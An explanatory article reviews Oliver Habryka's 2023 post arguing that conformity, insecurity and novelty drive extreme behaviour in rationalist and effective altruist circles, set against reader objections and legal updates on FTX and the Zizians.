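# Oliver Habryka on how rationalist and effective altruist communities produce extreme behavior

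## What was Habryka trying to explain?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The rationalist community grew up around the online forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Most people in either lead fairly quiet lives, but a few have gone to prison, are awaiting trial, or are dead. On 21 June 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, in which he tried to explain why some members come to behave in extreme ways.

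In short, Habryka thinks the ordinary wish to fit in can drive members of a group to extremes when the group holds up a demanding standard, its members feel insecure, and the less committed leave. How good this explanation is depends on what it has to cover, which readers began arguing about almost immediately.

Habryka knew both communities from the inside. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In 2015 and 2016 he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, and ran its main conference both years. In the comments he wrote that early CEA had "caused enormous harm". When another commenter, John Halstead, asked how, Habryka promised to find his earlier remarks on the subject. Two months later, after a reminder, he reported that he had searched for five or ten minutes and found nothing. The claim is therefore unsupported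 in the thread, but it shows that he was thinking about more than a few notorious outsiders.

Effective altruists focus on giving and career choice, while rationalists focus on thinking clearly. But many people belong to both communities, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they often share houses, employers and friends. Both communities also worry about existential risk, or "x-risk", meaning the danger of human extinction or something comparably final. Habryka treats them as one extended social network. He posted his essay on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site.

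The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX prompted Habryka to write. In the seven months since, he says, he had been thinking about what caused it and what caused other "crazy- or immoral-seeming" groups in the same network. He thought these cases had something in common, and that finding it might matter enormously for predicting how the network would affect the world.

Posts on LessWrong often open with an "epistemic status", a note in which the author states a level of confidence. In his, Habryka says that the hypothesis "doesn't add up to more than 50% of my probability mass" on explaining cases like FTX, Leverage Research and "the LaSota crew", and that he might be "really confused about the whole topic". He therefore considers his explanation at least as likely to fail as to succeed, but it is still his leading guess. A theory can lead without exceeding 50%, for example if it has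 40% and three rivals have 20% each.

In the body of the post, Habryka makes a bolder claim, attributing "the vast majority of the variance" in whether people turn crazy to their desire to fit in. The two statements are consistent if the percentage is his confidence in the theory and the line about variance is part of the theory itself. But readers who skip the opening note will think he was much more confident than he was.

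Readers mostly liked the post, which reached 164 points on the EA Forum and had 199 points and 110 comments on LessWrong in a 2025 snapshot. It does not appear in the ranked results of LessWrong's 2023 Review, in which users vote a year later on which posts have held up best. Both are weak evidence about whether Habryka was right, because points mostly reflect what people enjoyed in the first week, and a post can miss the Review's rankings simply because few users nominated it.

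### The three cases

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He called himself an effective altruist, said he was getting rich to give the money away, and for a while was among the movement's largest funders. FTX grew into the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange and collapsed in November 2022. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that, according to the sentencing judge, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried had moved customers' money to Alameda and spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments. Habryka wrote before the trial. Later in 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years.

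A federal appeals court in New York upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. In remarks to CNN that appear in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), the attorney Jeffrey Fisher argued that the victims did not really lose money and that the defence never got the chance to show it.

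The appeal judges had already addressed a version of this argument. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Bankman-Fried meant anyone to lose money. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges' ruling that the fraud was complete once the money reached Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money." The verdict therefore establishes what he did but leaves his motives fairly open, which matters for Habryka's question. A greedy man, a reckless optimist and someone desperate to impress his circle could all have made the same transfers.

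Leverage Research is the least clear of the three cases. Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, and it became a Bay Area organisation whose staff studied psychology, partly by experimenting on themselves and one another, hoping to learn how to improve the world on a large scale. It also hosted some of the first EA gatherings. The original group broke up in 2019, and a much smaller organisation continued under the same name. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of psychological harm there. No prosecution is known to have followed, so the evidence consists largely of what former members and their acquaintances have written. Habryka mentions Leverage only in his opening note. When he lists the cases that fit his theory, he discusses FTX and the LaSota crew but not Leverage.

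Habryka calls the people around Ziz LaSota, a militantly vegan blogger from the rationalist scene, "the LaSota crew". Newspapers now call them the Zizians. A LessWrong reader who held LaSota responsible for the deaths of several friends still thought it wrong to ignore the name LaSota goes by. Habryka, who had avoided "Ziz" deliberately, replied that it sounded as if LaSota had picked it to intimidate, and that giving a community's villain a glamorous name helps nobody.

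The violence began before Habryka's post and got worse after it. In November 2022, prosecutors allege, tenants from the group attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword in Vallejo, California. Lind survived and shot one of them dead. On New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, in their Pennsylvania home. Their daughter Michelle belonged to LaSota's circle. Habryka could have known about these events when he wrote the post in June 2023. In January 2025, someone killed Lind, and a few days later a shootout in Vermont left a border patrol agent and a member of the group dead. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, counts six homicides linked to the Zizians, whom he describes as a small, loosely connected group.

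On the Vermont and Pennsylvania killings, what exists so far is charges:

| Defendant | Accusation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Killing the border patrol agent in Vermont, January 2025 | Faces a possible death sentence if convicted; first hearing in over a year on 28 September |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents, and conspiracy | Charged in June; she denies involvement |
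| Ziz LaSota | Federal gun charges in Maryland | Will represent herself, as of November |

Youngblut's case has moved slowly. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports on the September hearing, at which the judge tried to settle disputes between the two sides. In July her lawyer had complained of waiting 18 months for evidence and receiving only a limited part of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). In the Pennsylvania case, the prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, told reporters he was certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged the deaths, but he could not say who her accomplices were or whether she fired the gun. Keays quotes a letter Zajko wrote to the media the year before, in which she said, "I didn't murder my parents." The prosecution of LaSota that Fenton (2026) describes in *Alleged Zizian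 cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* is about guns, not murder, although news reports routinely introduce her as the leader of a group linked to six deaths.

This matters for anyone using the Zizians as evidence about group psychology. No one disputes that several people near LaSota died violently, but a trial might show who planned what and whether anyone was acting to please anyone else.

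### What does "crazy" mean?

Habryka never defines "crazy". He uses it alongside "reckless", "immoral" and "extreme", and it has to cover both a huge fraud by the owner of a functioning business and the shooting of an elderly couple. A standard remedy on LessWrong is for readers to ask an author to "taboo" such a word, which means to say the same thing without it.

One commenter tried three definitions and found each too broad or too narrow. The first would include most of humanity, since many people repeatedly drink too much, knowing they will regret it. The second excluded anyone whose condition was incurable, and the obvious fix would include ordinary religious believers. The third already included them. The commenter suspected that the question was flawed because it presupposes that a very common human condition is rare and pathological. The best version the commenter could come up with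 was why people sometimes depart from the norm suddenly, incoherently and in ways that harm them. Even that might be loaded. Outsiders can see that North Koreans may have good reasons to defect, but a loyal communist there could still ask why some compatriots "turn crazy" and try it. Many who try fail, end up worse off and say they regret it.

The analogy has some force against anyone who uses "crazy" to mean "unlike us", but much less against Habryka's actual examples. Another reader pointed out that people can decide their society is cruel and deluded without concluding that personally killing those they think evil is a good plan. There are milder ways to break away from society, such as starting an online community.

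Another commenter proposed that the craziness lay in the gap between people's beliefs and their actions, using Charles Manson's followers as the model. Many people considered sane have preached a coming race war, but the Manson killings made no sense even if one accepted the prophecy. On this view, it is not crazy to believe that factory farming is an atrocity or that evildoers deserve punishment, but killing the Zajkos, if members of the group did it, would have advanced neither cause. The commenter thought FTX's conduct was crazy in the same way, since letting Alameda fail would have been far less ruinous than robbing a successful exchange to save it.

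This is the most useful definition the thread produced, because one can apply it without first deciding whose values are right. But almost any act looks coherent if we credit the person with strange enough premises, and some readers were ready to do so. The definition also doesn't measure harm, since the theft at FTX would have been just as bad if the plan behind it had been perfectly logical. One commenter remarked that stealing from mostly rich people to donate the money was not obviously crazy. Another replied that they knew people who had trusted FTX partly because of Bankman-Fried's standing among effective altruists, and who had lost most of their life savings.

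Habryka was trying to explain reckless, violent, fraudulent or abusive conduct by people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. "Extreme behavior" is a safer label for this conduct because it doesn't imply a diagnosis, but it covers very different kinds of acts.

### Do the cases belong together?

In a comment on Habryka's EA Forum post, Sarah Levin said the three cases were too different to be worth explaining together. One was a global-scale fraud, another was an employee driven to a breakdown, and the third was a sword attack on a landlord. Levin saw no reason to expect a common cause, since the groups worked differently and had different effects on the world. Levin would rather have asked why effective altruists and rationalists tolerate so many odd people, but admitted that without this tolerance not much of either movement would be left.

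A commenter with the username DC agreed that the particulars matter, but warned that if we study each disaster only in isolation, we learn lessons that apply only to that disaster. DC suggested that the common element was "Perverse Maximization", in which someone decides they have found the right thing and zealously applies it over and over. DC saw the same intolerance of uncertainty in effective altruists who can never settle on a choice because a better one might exist, though these people mostly just make themselves miserable.

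DC is right that different outcomes can share a cause. Alcohol can cause a car crash, a bar fight and a lost job, but we accept it as the explanation because we can check that the people involved had been drinking. Habryka offers no comparable evidence that his proposed cause was present at Leverage. Some readers also doubted that FTX needed a special explanation. David Mathers, on the EA Forum, suggested that it "might have just been greed", since probably only a handful of people knew about the fraud, and a commenter on LessWrong called it a totally ordinary financial crime. If they are right, the inquiry should not include FTX, the event that prompted it.

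Habryka's choice of cases makes this harder to settle. He started from one social network and picked out groups in it that had gone badly wrong. That is natural for someone who helps run the network and wants to prevent the next disaster, but it is a weak way to establish a pattern. Any community of many thousands of ambitious people will contain some fraud and abuse over a decade or so, and perhaps a killing.

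Habryka thought the groups were alike in the pressures they put on the people inside them. He did not group them as cults, as many outsiders would have, and said in the comments that arguing against the "cult" model was a central aim of the post. He complained that people who use that model list sinister traits and treat a group as more frightening the more of them it has. FTX, he said, "just wasn't that much of a cult", yet it did enormous damage. His focus on pressure gives him a possible reply to Levin, since the same pressure could end in fraud in one group and in violence in another, depending on what each group admired.

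## How can the wish to fit in lead to extreme behavior?

Most people dress, talk and work more or less like those around them. Habryka thinks this habit makes most people boring and a few people extreme, depending on what their group rewards. In the comments, he summarized the causes of extreme behavior as "conformity + insecurity + novelty".

Habryka starts from the claim that most people will drastically change how they see themselves and what they are willing to do under fairly weak social pressure. Some groups also apply strong pressure, for example by love-bombing (showering a newcomer with affection). He puts online mobs in the same category because they too provoke extraordinarily strong reactions.

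People are also slow to leave a group. Someone in an abusive group could often find a better one with a few weeks of effort, though perhaps not a great one, since friendships take time. In Habryka's experience, people rarely consider this and stay attached to whichever group they happened to end up in.

Habryka concludes that around 90% of people could be pressed into extreme beliefs, extreme violence or highly immoral acts if their surroundings rewarded it. He mentions Milgram's obedience experiments and military drafts in passing but doesn't explain how he got the number, so it is best read as "nearly everyone". The claim is about what people could do, not what they are likely to do. If he is right, a community can't protect itself just by screening out bad people, because nearly everyone who passes the screening could still be pressed into extreme behavior.

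Habryka argues that most people are harmless because dangerous groups don't last, so the groups that remain for people to conform to are mostly moderate. Nobody has to plan this, because a group that drives its members to extremes makes enemies or destroys itself, usually quite quickly. A moderate religion may teach some strange things, but it mostly gets people to look after themselves, so it can survive for centuries and become the main social setting for a large part of humanity.

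The recipe includes "novelty" because a new group hasn't been through this filter. Its customs might be harmless or dangerous, and its members have no track record to judge them by.

One LessWrong reader familiar with spiritual communities suggested testing for bad groups by sincerely naming any weird power dynamic out loud, since many such groups will throw you out for it. Habryka doubted that this would identify the extremist ones. Big corporations, universities and the largest religions are full of weird power dynamics and would react just as defensively, but they rarely lead people to do radical things. The reader replied that such dynamics still do harm, even where other forces keep the institution from imploding. That seems right, because selection favors groups that last, and a group can last a very long time while treating people badly.

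### From a normal group to a signaling race

Habryka's story begins with a fairly normal group that has a demanding standard outside any one member, such as devotion to God or helping as many people as possible. Members who seem to live by the standard gain status and respect. The group also decides who belongs by a vague consensus about who meets the standard, not by a written test. At this stage the group looks benign, like people getting together to become good improv actors.

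If members feel insecure enough, or all badly want a share of something scarce, each has a reason to show more devotion, often at considerable personal sacrifice. People who don't want to live like this leave, and the standard rises for those who remain. This leads to a signaling race, in which members devote more and more of their resources to meeting the standard and profess increasingly extreme beliefs to prove that they meet it. Habryka adds that the group often loses so many people along the way that it can't keep going.

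Habryka credits Yudkowsky with the part about departures. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, took the name from physics. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, since each takes more than its share of the energy. In a group, the moderates leave and the remaining group becomes more fanatical, which is the opposite of cooling. Jeffrey Kursonis, a reader with years of experience in religious communities, found it easier to think of a sauce, which gets stronger as the water boils off.

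Yudkowsky's best example is the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. When her long affair with her follower Nathaniel Branden came out, a substantial fraction of her movement left with Branden. Those who stayed really believed in her, except perhaps for some undecided people, who from then on heard only one side. Yudkowsky had also watched a few people on a mailing list insult its libertarians until most of them quit. The list's politics moved well to the left, though he doubted anyone had planned it.

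Yudkowsky was mainly explaining what happens after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal. In Habryka's account, the process can happen without a shock, because the standard keeps pushing people out.

Later research has undercut one of Yudkowsky's cases. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* opens with the puzzle of why cults often come back stronger after a prophecy fails, and draws on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that the leader recanted and the group dissolved. Kelly also cites research in which failed predictions hurt recruitment among the Jehovah's Witnesses, another of Yudkowsky's examples. So cults may come back stronger less often than Yudkowsky thought. Moderates could still be the first to leave a troubled group,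 but their departure may end the group instead of radicalizing it. Habryka allows for both outcomes, which makes his account less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

An invented example, not Habryka's, shows how much departures can change a group. Ten members have devotion levels from 1 to 10, and anyone more than 3 points below the average leaves.

| What happens | Devotion of those present | Average |
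|---|---|---|
| The group forms | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 |
| Members 1 and 2 leave | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.5 |
| Member 3 leaves | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 |
| The top three each show 2 more | 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 | 7.9 |
| Member 4 leaves | 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 | 8.5 |
| Member 5 leaves | 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 | 9.2 |
| Member 6 leaves | 7, 10, 11, 12 | 10 |

Departures first raise the average from 5.5 to 7 without anyone becoming more devoted. They stop when seven members are left, then resume when the top three start showing off. The extra effort alone raises the average by less than 1 point, but the departures it causes add another 2. Member 7, who was exactly average before the showing off began, is now the least devoted remaining member and only just inside the limit.

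Habryka says people hardly ever leave bad groups, but evaporative cooling only works if they do, a tension he doesn't discuss. Probably people with friends and work elsewhere leave, while those without stay and pretend. Suppose member 4 is too frightened to leave after the top three show more devotion, and fakes one extra point of it. The average is then 8, nobody is more than 3 points below it, and all seven stay. The pretence slows the cooling, but it also makes the group look more devoted than it is.

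Yudkowsky's *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, from the same month, adds that none of this requires unusual people. He argues that groups with an unusual goal drift toward cultishness by default, as food spoils when the refrigerator loses power. Having a noble goal doesn't prevent this, and neither does calling the goal "rationality". Habryka agrees that ordinary human nature is enough to cause the problem. But Yudkowsky also wants people to ask how cultish a group is, and where, which is uncomfortably close to the scoring of groups that Habryka complained about.

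### Why don't clever members stop it?

Habryka thinks that having many smart people helps both communities notice when a standard has become absurd, but not enough. Members have nowhere to look up the standard, because it is whatever everyone else believes it is. He calls the resulting confusion "social miasma" and refers readers to an essay by the rationalist writer Duncan Sabien, *Common Knowledge and Social Miasma*, for details.

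"Common knowledge" is a technical term here, which LessWrong's reference page *Common Knowledge* defines as information that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. All ten employees in an office might privately think that working every weekend is pointless. If they said so in a meeting, they could all go home. But if nobody does, each of them sees nine colleagues at their desks on Saturday and concludes that the group expects weekend work.

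A nervous member therefore finds it safer to do what others will take for devotion than to work out what would serve the ideal. This favors behavior that people crudely associate with the ideal. Working until you collapse, for example, looks like commitment to helping the world, even if it leaves you unable to help anyone. Habryka argues that people get away with behavior that contradicts the standard if it looks like an attempt to follow it. As a result, the group's actions can be much more stupid than its average member's own thinking.

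Another reader described why such a false consensus can last. We all defer a little to common sense, and we easily mistake what we have picked up from others for what we have seen ourselves, so the accepted story can drift far from what people have actually observed. But it usually contains enough wisdom that each person is still better off going along with it than going their own way, so it persists. Intelligence does little to prevent this, since a clever member may correctly conclude that speaking up would leave them worse off.

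One commenter suggested that if leaders seem anxious, members can show devotion by being anxious too, and that anxious people tend to fixate on problems without solving them. The commenter had noticed this in conversations about climate change, and remembered a backlash for suggesting that it might not be an extinction risk. Someone else objected that corrupt leaders usually try to seem calm and in control.

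John Halstead agreed with nearly all of Habryka's post but thought social judgment does more than intelligence to keep a group sane. He expected effective altruists to have less of it because he believed many of them are autistic. David Mathers replied that you could just as easily predict the opposite, since autistic people may be better at ignoring a group's shibboleths. Without statistics, he said, neither guess deserves much weight. The only figures anyone produced came from a 2020 survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. A simple comparison found no significant difference in autism between readers who identified as effective altruists and those who didn't.

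Ryan Carey asked whether the model explains only followers. Habryka said, without much confidence, that leaders are mostly products of the same process. In his own experience the pressure on a leader is often greater, because more people care what a leader believes and try to influence it. From this he predicted that extremists who act entirely alone should be very rare, and small groups of them much more common.

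### What makes these communities prone to it?

The explanation so far is not specific to effective altruists or rationalists, and Habryka thinks much of their trouble comes from being unconventional. But he names four features that make the trouble worse.

Rationalist and effective altruist communities attract people who are unwelcome elsewhere, including many autistic people, trans people and atheists from religious families, who have more to lose if they are cast out. The communities also attract very ambitious people, and their standards encourage more ambition. A person who wants to fix the world can always use more money and influence, so there never seems to be enough, even in good times. Both features add to the insecurity that starts the race to fit in.

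Isolation removes checks on extreme behavior. Older groups have norms that might protect them against the most destructive ideas, but rationalist and effective altruist communities share few of these norms. Habryka doesn't want to adopt all of them, because many norms that keep a group stable also stop it from innovating or thinking hard.

The remaining feature is the content of the standard, which best explains why outsiders get hurt. Monks who compete in devotion may end up meditating all day, which mainly harms the monks. Effective altruists and rationalists admire people who do big things and think on the scale of the whole world, and competing to do that can lead to fraud or terrorism.

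David Moss suggested that in the parts of effective altruism outside rationalist circles, social pressure mostly pushes people toward "boring" practices. That would fit Habryka's theory, but only if someone can tell in advance which standards will lead to boring practices and which will lead to disaster.

### What would help?

Habryka offers six pieces of advice. He doesn't assign each to a particular step, but most of them match one fairly naturally.

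| Advice | Step it would interrupt |
|---|---|
| Stay out of positions of insecurity | Members show more devotion to keep their place |
| Avoid groups with strong evaporative cooling or steep differences in status | Departures raise the standard |
| Have roots in more than one group | One group's approval comes to matter too much |
| Avoid attracting people with few other options | Members stay and compete because they have nowhere to go |
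| Be wary of secrecy | The race runs on without outside checks |
| Use surveys and open discussion | Members guess at what the others expect |

Habryka admits that his advice about insecurity is hard to follow for anyone who hopes to change the world. He suggests treating desperation as a warning sign, especially when it concerns something the group admires, and getting used to the thought that you may fail. One LessWrong commenter on his post read this as telling people to avoid any situation that brings out their insecurities, as if insecurities were permanent. The commenter would rather examine and resolve them, arguing that stable confidence doesn't come from knowing that other people like you. Another reader answered that people with a steady family, enough money and supportive friends tend to be less insecure, and that confidence which depends on such things still protects them. Resolving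 an insecurity is surely better than avoiding whatever brings it out, but it can take years, and someone whose new employer is also offering a room in the company house has to decide within the month.

Belonging to several groups is the least controversial safeguard. Habryka thinks being in even two very intense groups is safer than being in one, and a commenter quoted Eric Chisholm's version of the idea, "the secret to cults is to be in at least two of them". Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with such groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), also recommends keeping several social circles.

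Turning away people with few other options is uncomfortable. Outsiders naturally want to welcome other outsiders, and doing so is often good. But a commenter familiar with rationality camps for young people pointed out that someone with a single source of support may do desperate things to keep it. The camps constantly struggle to welcome newcomers without making them dependent.

Making it easier to leave helps the moderates who go, but it leaves the remaining members with fewer moderates among them. Yudkowsky advised groups to hold on to dissenters, and to wait until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out. If a group expels its oddest members, slightly less odd people become the oddest and may be expelled next. He even saw some value in an articulate troll, whose wild objections make milder ones look reasonable. But he also cited the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view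 that a science makes real progress only once it stops trying to be accessible to outsiders, so a group that never excludes anyone may not get much done.

Habryka gives two examples of how secrecy can cut people off from outside advice. A person involved in a crime can't ask a friend whether the next step is wise, because the friend might turn them in. A person working on a dangerous technology has a similar problem, since asking for advice may mean leaking the details. In the second case the secrecy may be justified, and then the work can't be done without losing outside advice.

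Surveys are the most direct way to counter social miasma, because they replace guesses about what others think with answers. Nathan Young was already running opinion polls of effective altruists and thought they could help a lot. Joseph Lemien liked the idea but worried about relying on whoever is active on Twitter.

Chana Messinger wasn't sure how much uncertainty a community should want to remove. Some clarity is healthy, but a live ranking of where everyone stands would be "wildly bad". Messinger's best guess was that describing how things are helps and telling people to shape up hurts, though it is hard to know in advance which of these a given survey will do. In the ten-member example, a poll showing that most people privately find the standard excessive would calm everyone down, but member 4 could use a published table of devotion scores to see exactly how much more to fake. Habryka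 similarly thinks public discussion can make things worse once it turns into persecuting people or policing their thoughts.

Aaron Bergman questioned whether the pressure to fit in should be reduced at all. Bergman wrote that the forces that make people crazy seem to be the same ones that get them to do anything good or interesting. For example, someone who gives away a tenth of their income partly to impress their friends has still given it away. For Bergman, a core job of the movement's organizations and leading figures is to make sure that the behavior people get credit for does good. Credit will never match good done perfectly, so very intense places like FTX will go wrong. Habryka spends most of his time with effective altruists who live in Berkeley or in a shared house with other members, but most probably don't live that way, and Bergman suspected that they could do with slightly more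 pressure.

This is a good objection to applying the remedies everywhere, but it doesn't count against the mechanism itself. An isolated student who gives nothing and knows no other effective altruists has little use for a warning about signaling races. As a compromise, Jobst Heitzig suggested in reply to Bergman that people aim for something ambitious but finite, and when they reach it, check that the goal still makes sense before setting a bigger one.

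## Do ideas, fear of AI or personality explain it better?

Many readers agreed with Habryka that groups pressure people, but doubted that this was the main cause of the disasters. Some blamed the culprits' ideas, while others blamed fear of AI, cult-like habits or the character of the people in charge.

### Did they act on what they believed?

The most direct challenge on LessWrong came from iceman, whose simpler explanation in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies* was that "taking ideas seriously isn't healthy". Rationalists use the phrase to mean acting on everything a belief implies. Most people don't do this. They might agree that their holiday money could save a stranger's life and still go on holiday. In iceman's view, people who join a group for the company stay sane, like churchgoers who are "there for the church but not the religion", while the sincere believers get into trouble.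 If so, the wish to fit in protects people, which is the opposite of what Habryka argues.

Bankman-Fried was iceman's first example, because of his views on the St. Petersburg paradox. In this imaginary game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails, and doubles the prize every time it lands heads. The average prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. Most people take this as a warning against judging gambles by their average payoff. In interviews, Bankman-Fried repeatedly endorsed judging them that way, and said he would keep taking double-or-nothing bets.

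The second example was LaSota, who took seriously an idea from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, that you should always act as if someone were simulating you to find out what sort of agent you are. The idea has a sensible basis, since people rarely bother to threaten someone they know will never give in. But a person who applies it to everything has a reason to react extremely to every slight. iceman thought even killing the Zajkos could make sense to someone who saw it as a message to the simulators.

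The commenter lc, who had made the comparison with Charles Manson, replied that the acts did not follow from the beliefs. As lc understood it, LaSota feared that AI companies would turn the whole future into a torture zone for animals. Killing an elderly couple in Pennsylvania would do nothing to prevent that and could get the group locked up. lc thought status better explained both these acts and the fraud at FTX. LaSota wanted to keep followers close, and the FTX team wanted to go on looking like wildly successful altruists. This is close to Habryka's view, though it emphasizes keeping a high position more than being allowed to stay in the group.

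When iceman answered that the fraud would look worthwhile to someone who had "galaxy brained" the paradox, meaning reasoned about it far too cleverly, another user, dxu, called this "conceding a big part of your argument". dxu argued that if the fraud only looked good on a mistaken reading of expected utility theory (the standard mathematical account of choice under risk), the mistake is to blame, and the more outlandish the mistake, the less the theory has to do with it. dxu said Bankman-Fried discredits the theory about as much as the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra discredits quantum mechanics, and pointed out that nobody had written down the calculation that supposedly favored the fraud.

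Another commenter then made a better case for iceman's side. Everyone misapplies theories now and then, the commenter argued, but people who derive their plans from a theory can make catastrophic mistakes, while those who mostly copy their neighbors and learn from experience will make ordinary ones. Replying that the true theory would never have recommended the crime doesn't help much, because the sober theorists who say this often haven't found the error. They are just assuming that a true theory won't wildly contradict common sense.

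This argument works even if dxu is right about the theories, but it still assumes that the theory came first. The reply was that grandiose people make up theories to justify what they already wanted to do, whereas sane people use theories all the time without anyone noticing. Bankman-Fried's case slightly favors iceman, since Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he had an exchange. He had held his view about risk for years, but that doesn't show he was thinking about it when he moved the customers' money.

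### A bet with a good average

The commenter who defended iceman's side also argued that a person could ruin themselves without making any error. A financier might be offered a bet with an 11% chance of multiplying their money by ten and an 89% chance of losing everything. The expected value, or average result weighted by probability, is 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 times the stake, a gain of 10%. A financier who cares only about the average should therefore take the bet, and then take it again with the winnings.

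| Rounds | Expected value | Chance of having anything left | Amount left if every round is won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times the stake | 1 in 9 | 10 times the stake |
| 2 | 1.21 times | 1 in 83 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1.33 times | 1 in 750 | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 1.61 times | 1 in 62,000 | 100,000 times |

After five rounds the average looks better than ever, but all of it comes from a 1 in 62,000 chance that the financier has 100,000 times the original stake rather than nothing.

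Whether this is foolish depends on how much the bettor values extra money. The bet is rational for someone with "linear utility", for whom the tenth million is worth as much as the first. A commenter objected that no human financier is like that. Someone who values each doubling of their wealth equally would do best to bet only about 1% of what they own.

Altruists have more reason than most people to treat utility as linear in money, because a second million can buy as many malaria nets as the first. Bankman-Fried said his own utility was linear in money. One commenter doubted that he meant it literally but thought he was confused about the math.

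Even so, the example doesn't fit FTX very well. A willingness to take any bet with a good average outcome is no reason to take a bad one, and another commenter thought most of FTX's bets were probably bad even by Bankman-Fried's own standards. Schemes like this almost never end well, and the damage from a collapse grows each time someone doubles down. That commenter suspected that Bankman-Fried's views on risk were characteristic of him but incidental, and that the real problem was a type of person who feels invincible. Also, unlike the financier in the example, who bets their own money, Bankman-Fried was betting his customers' money, and an altruist who counts everybody's losses has to count theirs.

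### Do some ideas make people more dangerous?

Several readers blamed particular ideas. One blamed consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, arguing that people who think they are on track to save the world can easily conclude that they may do whatever it takes. This commenter reported seeing people as objects until moving away from consequentialism.

Someone else added that consequentialist plans tend to be long, and a single wrong step can ruin them. With a dozen steps and 95% confidence in each, the chance that all of them are right is only 54%, assuming the errors are independent. People rarely do this calculation, so they are much too confident in the plan. Another person replied that this applies only when every step has to be right. If a conclusion rests on a dozen separate arguments, any one of which would be enough, more arguments make it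 more likely to be true. The same person held that most ethical theories lead to bizarre conclusions if taken to an extreme. DC, whose idea of "Perverse Maximization" was meant to cover all three cases, thought the sword attack on the landlord came from following moral rules too zealously, not from adding up consequences.

Another reader put more weight on existential risk combined with a low discount rate, which is how much less we value a benefit for each year we have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving a life 200 years from now counts for about 1/370 as much as saving one today. At zero, it counts in full, and so do all the lives that might come after it. If you also believe your group can influence whether humanity survives, you can justify things you would never normally consider. This reader thought most of the feared catastrophes probably wouldn't happen.

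One commenter blamed the rejection of tradition above everything else. In the commenter's view, society used to frown on unusual ways of living, such as polyamory and drug use, partly because the people who chose them were more often manipulative. The commenter thought rationalists tend to ask only whether everyone consented, which leaves easily manipulated people unprotected. The commenter also counted group houses as unusual, but a reply pointed out that living with extended family used to be normal and that living alone is the recent experiment.

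None of these explanations easily accounts for the thousands of people who hold the same ideas and live quietly. The ideas might raise the risk for everyone who holds them, but we can't use them to predict which few will commit fraud or kill someone. Habryka can at least point to differences in how insecure people are and how harshly their group treats them.

On the EA Forum, Michael_PJ suggested how ideas could harm even people who don't believe them. Effective altruists and rationalists enjoy unconventional thinking, and they are expected to discuss a well-presented idea on its merits, however strange it sounds. After enough of this, Michael_PJ thought, their "insane idea alarm" stops working. Most people would run away if someone invited them to live under quasi-military discipline in a house he ruled, but a rationalist might wonder whether it was an innovative way to build teams that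 could save the world. Chana Messinger agreed and added that such a culture attracts people who are already unusually open-minded.

This explanation fits well with Habryka's, since he mostly explains why members of a bad group become more extreme, while Michael_PJ explains why sensible people would join one, or fail to object when a friend does. Another EA Forum reader, Muireall, cited "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It objects to the rationalist project of creating people who will believe anything once someone has proved it to them. A person who can't refute a clever argument for something terrible may be safer ignoring the argument.

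### Is fear of AI the cause?

Fear of AI, which Habryka's post does not name as a cause, came up on LessWrong when a commenter described what they had believed before reading the post. In this view, some people are always "looking for something to go crazy about" and will spiral around whatever they find. The claim that AI is likely to kill us all attracts them. Other people who hear it do something useful or merely symbolic about it, or ignore it. The rationalist community would then have more than its share of extreme behavior because of who turns up, not because of what happens to them there.

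The commenter recognized that this conflicts with Habryka's view that surroundings matter most, since the flypaper theory depends on traits people already had. The commenter wasn't yet sure how to settle the question. One way would be to compare what members were like before they joined. If the flypaper theory is right, the worst offenders should already have gone through similar spirals over other things.

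The best reply was that AI played little part in the three cases. Its author remembered Bankman-Fried thinking that AI was unlikely to kill very many people, and that it might not be so bad if it did, because the AI might have experiences just as valuable as ours. Leverage had little to do with AI. The LaSota crew cared about it somewhat more, but none of their beliefs seemed to depend on it.

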